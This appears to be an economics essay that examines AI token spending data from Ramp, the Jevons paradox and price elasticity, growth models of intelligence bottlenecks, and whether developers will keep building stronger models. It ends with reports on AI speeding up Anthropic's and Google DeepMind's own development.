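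Ramp's low figure also understates the risk to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies that use these platforms spend heavily on AI. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that their median spending on AI in June was $248 per employee, 23 times that of the median AI buyer. If a few hundred of them moved most of their work to the platforms, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a lot of money, but Ramp's count of customers would hardly change. In June, however, 96.4% of the companies using these platforms were still buying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

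### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each job needed less coal, but cheaper power made many more jobs worthwhile. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an economist was using this *Jevons paradox* to explain why AI bills would keep growing as tokens got cheaper.

When people apply the paradox to AI, they usually mean that total spending on tokens rises when the price falls. That happens if the price elasticity of demand is above one.

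Jevons was writing about the use of a resource, though, and the resource behind a token is computing power. If a developer lowers its prices by cutting its profit margin, and customers buy 30% more tokens for the same money, its revenue is flat but its data centres have about 30% more work to do. The developer would be worse off, while its chip supplier would gain. If tokens were cheaper because each one needed less computing, the chip supplier might not gain either.

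Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% over August and September together, according to figures Ramp gave TechCrunch, summarised in UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Kharazian wrote in an October letter for Ramp that customers kept using more tokens throughout. In October, spending grew another 1.65% while the average price of a million tokens fell 21%.

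From October's figures we can work out a rough elasticity. Customers paid 1.0165 times as much in total and 0.79 times as much per token, so they bought 1.0165/0.79 ≈ 1.29 times as many tokens. For changes this large, economists compare logarithms:

ln(1.29) / −ln(0.79) ≈ 1.1.

The same calculation gives very different results for other dates and customers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The November figures compare the week ending on the 15th with the same week a month earlier.

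| Data | Price per token | Tokens bought | Spending | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July | −13.6% | +59% | +37% | 3.2 |
| Ramp, October | −21% | +29% | +1.65% | 1.1 |
| Ramp, mid-November | −11.2% | +27.2% | +12.0% | 2.0 |

The result rose from 1.1 to 2.0 in a few weeks, which would be strange if the calculation measured how customers respond to price. Developers also released new models during that time, and staff found new uses for agents, so some of the growth would have happened at the old prices.

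The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens of a strong model at $2 per million and 100 million of a weak one at 50 cents, so it pays an average of $1.25 per million. If it moves half its work on the strong model to the weak one, the average falls 30%, to 88 cents, even though no seller has cut a price. The lower average can't have caused the company to switch, because it resulted from the switch.

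Caching also distorts the estimate. If agents read much more cached text, which costs very little, the number of tokens rises and the average price per token falls, while spending stays about the same. The formula then gives an elasticity close to one, even if nobody responded to price.

### Did the paradox break?

Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, thinks lower prices stopped leading to higher spending in the autumn. In an interview published on 18 November, he told Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke". Freedom Bunker, a website that republishes financial commentary, quotes the interview at length.

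Glyman's explanation is that many jobs need only a certain level of intelligence. If a job requires an IQ of 120, raising a model's IQ from 70 to 90 to 115 brings very large returns, but going from 120 to 150 may add nothing. Accounting might be such a job. He also suspects that a simpler model could do most of the work for which Ramp's own staff use frontier models.

This is a good reason for a company to choose a cheaper model, but it doesn't explain why the company wouldn't use that model more. If a model with an IQ of 120 can do the accounts and its price halves, accountants can have it check every receipt instead of a sample. Demand for smarter models might level off while demand for accounting work kept growing, and the paradox is about the amount of work. For total spending to stall, the customer must also have little extra work for the cheaper model, or be slow to give it any.

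Ramp's own figures don't fit well with saturation across the whole market either. If most customers had stopped valuing extra capability, frontier models should have lost share of spending, but they gained almost two percentage points in October. Their share of tokens fell in August, which fits Glyman's account better, since we would expect this if companies were discovering that many jobs didn't need Opus or Fable.

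Glyman said the effect might not last, because new models could restore the old pattern. By the time the interview appeared, the mid-November figures showed spending growing faster than at any time since July. Those figures cover a single week and could be a fluke, but TechCrunch had also reported an 8.9% rise between 23 September and 23 October, much more than the 1.65% between the calendar months. The result evidently depends a good deal on where the month starts and ends.

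Growth in AI adoption has paused before in Ramp's data. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of businesses paying for AI had stuck at 45% in November 2025, but eleven months later it was 56.8%. In April 2026, Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* listed the prediction that AI would become a commodity as a failed one, because spending on tokens had grown thirteenfold. Five months later, Kharazian warned that businesses had begun to treat tokens as a commodity.

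### Other reasons for the stall

Kharazian blames price cuts more than weak demand. Between the start of August and early September, the price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 38% to 48 cents for OpenAI and by 22% to 90 cents for Anthropic. OpenAI had cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and in September it halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A price cut lowers the bill for existing work right away, but a company may need months to build something new with the cheaper tokens. Spending could therefore stall for a while even if the elasticity over a year were well above one.

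Two developers with equally strong models may start a price war even if every customer wants a better model. Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare each model with the others on sale. Anthropic could still charge nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI in September, which suggests that its customers saw some difference between the two companies' models.

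Fixed budgets could produce the same figures. Suppose a company allows its engineers $10,000 a month for tokens. If the price halves, they can use twice as many tokens and the company still spends the same amount. The elasticity is then one, close to the 1.1 calculated for October. Many companies had imposed limits by then. Soni reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped use. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, explained in June how to hold spending steady while token use grows.

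Many of these companies had previously encouraged waste. In the spring, some managers rewarded staff for using as many tokens as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon and Meta shut down their internal leaderboards for token use in May. At about the same time, Anthropic and GitHub switched business customers from flat subscriptions to usage-based pricing. An engineer with a flat subscription has no reason to choose a weaker model for an easy job, so some of the earlier demand for frontier models came from people who paid nothing extra for them. If those people switch to cheaper models, it may be only because the stronger ones now cost them more to use.

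Companies also found ways to do the same work with the same models for less money. A finance manager at AngelList, quoted in a press release by Ramp (2026), learned that the company was losing $10,000 a month by not using caching, and its engineers fixed the problem that day. State of AI describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Writer changed only the software that directs the models. The cost per task fell by 41% with no loss of quality.

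Ramp sells tools for controlling AI costs, including a router, so it gains when companies worry about those costs. In Ramp's example of routing, a coding agent used the cheap Luna model for 58 steps and Sol for only the last five. Ramp's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its anecdotes and dramatic phrases like "broke", but it doesn't make the payment data wrong.

Slow adoption is harder to separate from the other factors. The share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI is still growing, but only by about one percentage point or less a month. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and they were spending less than at their summer peak even though they used AI more. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. If other departments follow, total spending could rise again, but Kharazian expects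 customer-service teams to rely on cheaper and faster models. That kind of growth would support the Jevons paradox but add little to demand for frontier capability.

### How much of the growth comes from agents?

Agents are the main reason to expect token use to keep growing quickly, since they can work without waiting for a person. On OpenRouter, they have probably used more tokens than people every day since early February 2026. By August, agents averaged 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion, according to figures reported by Freedom Bunker. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which leaves at most about 1.1 trillion that developers could charge for at the full rate, so the agents' lead in spending must be much smaller than fivefold.

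Most of this work still seems to start with an employee. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, published on 30 November, Ramp looked at which days businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would have about a seventh (14%) of the week's tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments.

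OpenRouter and Ramp may both be right, since an engineer who starts an agent on Tuesday morning and returns to it after lunch is using an agent in working hours. But if agents depend on people to start and supervise them, cheaper tokens alone won't increase agent use without limit. A more reliable model might need less supervision, which would make capability more valuable and let a company use more tokens.

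### Who is in the sample

Ramp's customers aren't typical of American companies, or of companies worldwide. About 56% of them paid for AI in August 2026, while a US Census Bureau survey updated that month found that 22% of businesses used it, as Inc. Russia points out. Ramp's figure is based on payments and the Census Bureau's on survey answers, but Ramp also has many technology companies among its customers. The sample behind the Fable figures is skewed even further toward technology companies, so Kharazian thinks the model's actual share was probably lower than 6%.

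The figures also change after publication. Ramp closely tracks the 1% of its customers that spend the most on AI, and the table shows their median monthly spending per employee as reported in successive letters. The revised August figure is calculated from the growth rate in the October letter, and the exact amounts in the last column come from Freedom Bunker.

| Month of spending | August letter | September letter | October letter | November letter |
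|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | about $7,400 | $7,976 | $9,873 | |
| August | | $7,205 | about $8,570 | |
| September | | | $9,568 | $9,347 |
| October | | | | $10,199 |

Ramp raised its July figure for AI spending by a third in two months, first because late transactions arrived and then because it began to count more AI vendors. That revision was much larger than the 9.7% fall it first reported for August. Spending did drop in August, when many engineers are on holiday, and the revisions increased the fall to about 13%. By October these companies were spending more than in July.

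According to Ramp, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If that group cut its spending by 10%, the total would fall by 8%, and the other 99% would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. The median company on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, and it could double that while hardly affecting the developers' revenue.

These large buyers are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some AI companies buy tokens to resell inside their own products. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites a Reuters report that two unnamed customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and guesses that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. When such a reseller switches to a cheaper model, it chooses for thousands of programmers at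 once, including some who would have paid for the stronger one.

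## Can the rest of the economy limit what more intelligence is worth?

A drug company can quickly buy a thousand times as many tokens, but it can't expand its supply of laboratories, trial patients or permits that fast. If it needs those to turn an AI's ideas into medicines, most of the extra ideas will go unused. Some economists argue that shortages like this will stop additional intelligence from adding much to the economy. Their models support that conclusion for more copies of an AI that does the same tasks, but support it much less for a more capable AI that takes over tasks people still do.

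### Planes and pilots

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used this example in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) to introduce the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a task.

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even an extremely intelligent system. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories. Chaotic systems are very hard to predict. Laws and habits can keep a working technology out of use, as Amodei thinks happened with supersonic flight. The fifth limit is physics. Most of these limits weaken over time, because an intelligent enough system might help to build a bigger particle accelerator or invent a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

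Amodei guesses that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years' worth in a single year, because many experiments take time and have to be done one after another. He expects the speed-up to come mainly from new research tools, which he thinks depend more on insight than on long experiments. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The idea looks easier in hindsight than it was, because they also knew about many other curiosities that never led to a useful tool.

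These are guesses by Amodei, whose company sells AI, though his commercial interest might have led him to leave out the limits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought he was too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be worked around.

### An economy with two inputs

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, build a model of the whole economy around this idea. They divide it into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that someone could do remotely. The physical sector covers work that needs a body or a machine on the spot, including surgery and classroom teaching. Total output is

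*Y* = (*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *P* and *I* are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors and *τ* is the weight on the physical one. The exponent *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − *ρ*). Below one, the two are complements, like a recipe and a cook. Above one, they are substitutes, as when a video call replaces a business trip.

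With equal weights and *ρ* = −1, the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*I* + 1/*P*). In the table, *P* stays at 1 while *I* grows. The last two columns assume that suppliers of each input earn, for each unit, what the last unit adds to output, as they would in a competitive market.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output (*Y*) | Earned by suppliers of intelligence | Earned by suppliers of physical input |
|---|---|---|---|
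| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.96 |

Output never passes 2, however much intelligence the economy has. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. The third column is even worse for AI developers. When the economy uses 100 times as much intelligence, it produces nearly twice as much, but the suppliers of intelligence earn 96% less, and the gains go to the owners of laboratories and machines.

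Computers haven't followed this pattern. By Nordhaus's figures, computers and software grew as a share of the American capital stock even though the price of computing collapsed, probably in part because people kept finding new uses for them. In the table, by contrast, intelligence becomes more plentiful but never takes over work from the physical sector.

### How high is the ceiling?

The limit of 2 comes from the numbers chosen for the example. Kording and Marinescu's baseline has an elasticity of 0.6 and a physical-sector weight of only 20%. The next table shows how different assumptions affect output if both inputs start at 1.

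| Assumptions | Output at *I* = 10 | Output at *I* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, elasticity 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Physical weight 20%, elasticity 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 | about 11 |
| Physical weight 20%, elasticity 1.33 | 6.9 | 56 | none |
| Equal weights, elasticity 0.5, *P* = √*I* | 4.8 | 18 | none |

With the baseline values in the second row, the economy could grow elevenfold before more intelligence stopped raising output. It would be a long time before many companies noticed this limit.

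Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors directly. Kording and Marinescu borrow 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment. They chose the 20% weight to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more of the intelligence sector. Wages rise at first because plentiful AI makes everyone else's work more productive, and fall later because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. With a physical weight of 35%, wages only rise, so the later fall is a possibility rather than a forecast.

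Wages also depend on how fast the amount of AI grows. If it doubles every six months while automation proceeds, wages climb and then level off. If it doubles every two years and the two sectors are substitutes, wages dip before automation is complete, then grow without limit. More physical capital also helps workers, because those who move into physical jobs have more to work with.

In the last row of the table, each hundredfold increase in *I* also raises the physical input, *P*, tenfold, for instance because AI designs better machines or runs more robots. When intelligence is plentiful, output is roughly 2*P*, so it keeps growing as long as *P* does. If AI doubled *P* once and then had no further effect on it, the ceiling on output would rise from 2 to 4 and stay there.

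Physical inputs usually grow slowly. According to Kording and Marinescu, America's capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in three decades, and the decline is slowing. But language models have recently begun to control simulated robots. If the models become reliable enough for factories and hospitals, existing machines could do more work before anyone built new ones.

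### More AI or more capable AI?

Kording and Marinescu measure AI capital as effective compute, so increasing it mostly means having more AI. They separately measure the share of intelligence tasks that AI can do. The distinction matters because a large amount of weak AI may not replace a strong AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to standard growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

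In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much the difference could matter, using a model of research that separates how well machines do their tasks from how many of the tasks they can do. In his main example, a third of the research budget goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, machines perform half of the tasks, and the tasks are strong complements.

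| Change | Increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| They also take over 25% of the tasks people do | 4 times |
| They take over 90% instead | 225 times |

The last figure requires infinitely productive machines. If machines became only ten times as productive and took over 90% of human tasks, Jones's formula would give about 14 times, still far more than infinitely productive machines could achieve without taking over any new tasks. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments.

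Jones takes his estimate of the bottlenecks' strength partly from an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at differences between the people in research teams, so it may not apply to machines. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

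Charles Jones, a different economist, makes a similar point in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls these remaining human tasks *weak links*. They work across an entire economy the way O-ring effects work within a single job.

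In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the ones they already did. The exact percentage deserves little trust, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses automated each year, a step they call heroic.

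Their result also suggests that greater capability can be very valuable, though people usually cite it as a reason to expect slow growth from AI. A stronger model removes a weak link when it handles a task that people previously had to do, which another million copies of the old model wouldn't achieve. This advantage is worth more when it is harder to substitute one task for another.

How soon this would affect the economy depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become mathematically infinite around 2060. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and annual growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with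 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reports that Davidson and colleagues also found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### Training once and running many copies

A developer can train an AI model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas each surgeon has to be trained separately. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale. A developer that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of its model, and it can also spend twice as much computation on training, which makes each copy more productive.

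The argument assumes that output is proportional to

*I* × *T*^*c*,

where *I* is now the computing power used to run the model, *T* is the amount used to train it, and *c* describes how well training can stand in for running. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both *I* and *T* then quadruples output. If *c* were 0.5, output would rise about 2.8 times (2^1.5).

Even if producing intelligence has increasing returns, the economy as a whole may not. In the two-input example, quadrupling intelligence from 1 to 4 raises total output by 60%, but quadrupling it from 10 to 40 raises output by only 7%. Epoch AI sets this problem aside by assuming stable prices. It also notes that computing power used to train a model and computing power used to run it can substitute for each other only within a limited range, often a few powers of ten, and that each task probably has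 a level of training beyond which further training doesn't improve performance.

For hard tasks, the formula may understate the value of training, because it treats a weaker model with more computing power as equivalent to a stronger one with less. That is reasonable if the weaker model can try many times and recognise a correct answer. But if it can't do the task at all, extra running time won't help, and a better-trained model is worth much more than the formula implies.

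### Does intelligence itself have a limit?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that intelligence has a limit. The economist Noah Smith quotes his posts from March 2026 in an essay republished by Asia Times. Chollet thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into useful results, and such a ratio has a maximum. He compares making a system more intelligent to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can get most of those by using computers.

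This would limit AI even in an economy with unlimited laboratories and robots. Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks because the world is partly random. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. AI has become much better at forecasting since then, but it would refute them only if it forecast much better than the best people.

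Chaos is the clearest case of such a limit. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements ten times as precise extend the useful forecast by only about 3.3 days (2^3.3 ≈ 10). A more intelligent forecaster can use the measurements better but can't recover information they don't contain.

Mathematics doesn't have this problem. Smith's essay opens with an AI disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. But Smith suspects that a thoughtful person may already be about as good at deciding where to have lunch as anything could be.

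Even if Chollet is right that improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, buyers may still pay a lot for the last small improvements. A slightly uneven football is fine, but a slightly uneven ball bearing can ruin a machine. Similarly, a small increase in how reliably an AI completes each step can let it finish much longer jobs.

Smith gives several reasons why AI could transform the economy without being much smarter than people. The supply of AI can grow as factories make more chips, whereas nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much. AI could also use sensors to learn skills that workers can't put into words, such as how to make the mirrors used in chip factories. These examples are speculative and depend more on quantity, speed and memory than on greater intelligence. They would create demand for AI, but perhaps not for the most capable models.

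### More code than software

Software is a good test of these arguments because AI is very good at writing code and people still do much of the rest of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

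| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The gap is slightly exaggerated because only the commits figure includes agents that work alone. Those agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

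Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This bottleneck is so severe that, in the two-input formula with equal weights, unlimited AI would raise output by only about 26%. Review is probably part of the problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research which found that the extra output concentrated maintenance work on a shrinking number of experienced reviewers.

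Some of the gap may have other causes. AI can write longer code than a task needs, and a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. The GitHub study also misses most of the software that companies write for their own use.

Users are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, which a better coding model doesn't increase.

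Some evidence suggests that better tools can ease the bottleneck. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by another 20%. Demirer and colleagues' estimates suggest that autocomplete helps only with writing code, while agents also help at later stages. The agents had stronger models but also worked differently, so it's unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from capability.

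Checking may be the last of these tasks that AI takes over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people spend on oversight will limit growth. Output can still grow a lot before it reaches such a limit. If checking takes 1% of the hours in a job and AI does everything else, the same staff could complete up to 100 times as many jobs by only checking.

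### A bottleneck that AI removed

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, is the best example of AI removing a bottleneck. Biologists need the shape to understand what a protein does and which drugs might attach to it, and finding it by experiment can take months or years. The first AlphaFold won a prediction contest in 2018 but was usually too inaccurate to replace an experiment. Its 2020 successor was often about as accurate as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved by experiment.

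More copies of the 2018 version would hardly have done the same, because biologists would still have had to check most of its answers in a laboratory. The value came from a more capable system that passed the quality threshold. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle for AI in biology but acknowledges that it does only a narrow job.

A company that knows a protein's shape still has to find a drug, test whether it is safe and show that it works in patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. As a rule, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which Amodei says they approved in nine months. An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore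 shorten the trials as well as the search. But a trial meant to show that patients live ten years longer would still take about ten years, unless researchers found an earlier sign that reliably predicts longer survival.

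## Would developers stop building stronger models if most customers were satisfied?

Developers would probably keep building stronger models for some years. A small number of demanding buyers could pay for them, and developers also want them for their own research and to keep up with rivals. But customers eventually have to cover the cost, and OpenAI was spending about twice as much as it earned in the third quarter of 2026. If even the demanding buyers stopped paying more for better models, development would slow once investors were no longer willing to fund the losses.

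### A few buyers can pay for the frontier

A stronger model can be worth building even if most customers are satisfied, as long as the others would pay enough extra for it. Suppose a developer has ten million customers who are content with a cheap model, and 1,000 companies that each spend $1 million a month on its best one. A stronger model would cost $5 billion to develop, and the 1,000 companies would pay 50% more for it, which adds $500 million a month. Leaving aside the cost of running the model, the developer would get its money back in ten months, even if the ten million satisfied customers paid nothing extra.

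Real spending is similarly lopsided, with 1% of businesses accounting for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic by Ramp's count. OpenAI's products also show signs of a split market. The company sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Luna, Terra and Sol, each with several levels of reasoning effort. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, compared the 15 combinations on a general index of capability. For every setting of Terra, the middle size, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher for no more money or equally well for less. One index can't settle what every customer needs, but the result suggests that buyers will favor the cheaper and stronger models over those in between.

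Ten months is a long time to stay ahead, though. If rivals match the hypothetical developer's model after six months and the developer can no longer charge extra, it will have recovered only $3 billion of the $5 billion it spent.

### How fast does a model lose value?

A developer can lose even more money by not building a stronger model. Suppose that if it doesn't build the model, a rival will, and half of the 1,000 companies will switch to the rival. Building the model then protects $500 million a month in existing sales and earns another $500 million a month. Over six months, that comes to $6 billion, which makes the project worthwhile even though it would have lost money without the rival.

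Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a model of the industry around this pressure. They treat a trained AI model as an asset that loses value each year at a rate of

*δ*₀ + *δ*₁*g* + *δ*₂ × gap,

where *δ*₀ is ordinary wear, *g* is the growth rate of the technological frontier, and the gap is how far the company has fallen behind. With no gap, their numbers give 0.08 + 1.5 × 0.10, or 23% a year.

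They then simulate four equal companies and have one of them stop all research. That company's value falls by 23% a year. They present this as confirmation of the theory, but 23% is just the sum of the numbers they put in, so the simulation could hardly have given a different answer. Those numbers are also doubtful. The 8% for ordinary wear comes from writing off chips over five years, but doing so evenly takes off 20% a year, which would raise the total to 35%.

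Two of the simulation's results are also inconsistent. Zhang and Zhang define the 23% as the yearly rate at which the company loses market share, but also report that its share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. At 23% a year, it would still have about 12.5% of the market after three years (25% × e^(−0.69)). In another run, one company becomes much better at research. Its rivals' models then lose over 40% of their value a year, and that company takes nearly the whole market within five years. In the real market, several developers have so far stayed in business even though their models differ a good deal in capability.

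A more basic problem is that the theory leaves out satisfied customers. It assumes that demand always depends on how capable a model is compared with its rivals. The firm that appeals parking tickets gained almost nothing from a better model, so it would switch suppliers for a lower price but not because a competitor had released a more capable model.

Depreciation is still real, and it is probably much faster than 23% for a model sold at a fixed level of capability. If Altman is right that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, a developer that never improved its model would have to cut its price by 90% a year to match competitors.

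### The next cheap model

Even a developer with only satisfied customers has to keep making its models cheaper, and some of the research that does this also produces stronger models. Prices can fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, 11 weeks after its flagship GPT-5.5, and charged a fifth as much per token for it.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $5 | $1 |
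| Price per million tokens written | $30 | $6 |
| Benchmarks won, out of 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Agentic and professional benchmarks won, out of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Score on recalling details from long texts | 81.5% | 41.3% |

Kaliaperumal compared the scores in OpenAI's own launch tables. Luna lost most of the benchmarks but won most of those closest to paid work. A company whose agent fills in forms could save a lot of money by switching, while a law firm that needs one clause from a thousand pages would probably be worse off. A small model may also need more attempts to finish a task, so the price per token can overstate the savings.

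Developers can improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, a method called *distillation*, and by reusing training methods they worked out for the large one. Chinese developers' progress gives an idea of how much this helps. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American companies, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow those companies. Following them includes distillation and, for example, copying methods they have already shown to work.

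This reason to build stronger models is weaker than it may seem. If customers only want today's capability for less money, developers could spend years using the strong model they already have to train smaller ones, without training a stronger one first.

The overlap between research that cuts costs and research that raises capability matters more. A training method that reaches the same capability with a sixth of the computation will usually also reach a higher capability with the original amount. A company that looks for such methods only to cut its costs will therefore also learn how to build a stronger model, and building it may not cost much more.

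### Developers as their own customers

A developer may want a stronger AI model even when nobody outside the company has asked for one, because the model can do some of the thinking needed to build its successor. It can suggest a change to the training method, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the results. A phone company can't use a better phone to design the next one. Chip designers do simulate new chips on computers that contain the latest ones, but a faster processor only shortens the simulation, and engineers still have to think of the design and get a factory to make it.

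Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges that its models are still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on.

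In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. METR worked out in July what this might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as much research per person, and every formula METR tried gave more than twice as much. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, and the programmers on GitHub who wrote 17 times as many lines released only 1.3 times as much software.

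METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its November report found that the company's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

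The result calls for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a road map" for going faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The removal makes the report harder to check, but it also suggests that Anthropic considers the methods valuable.

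Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

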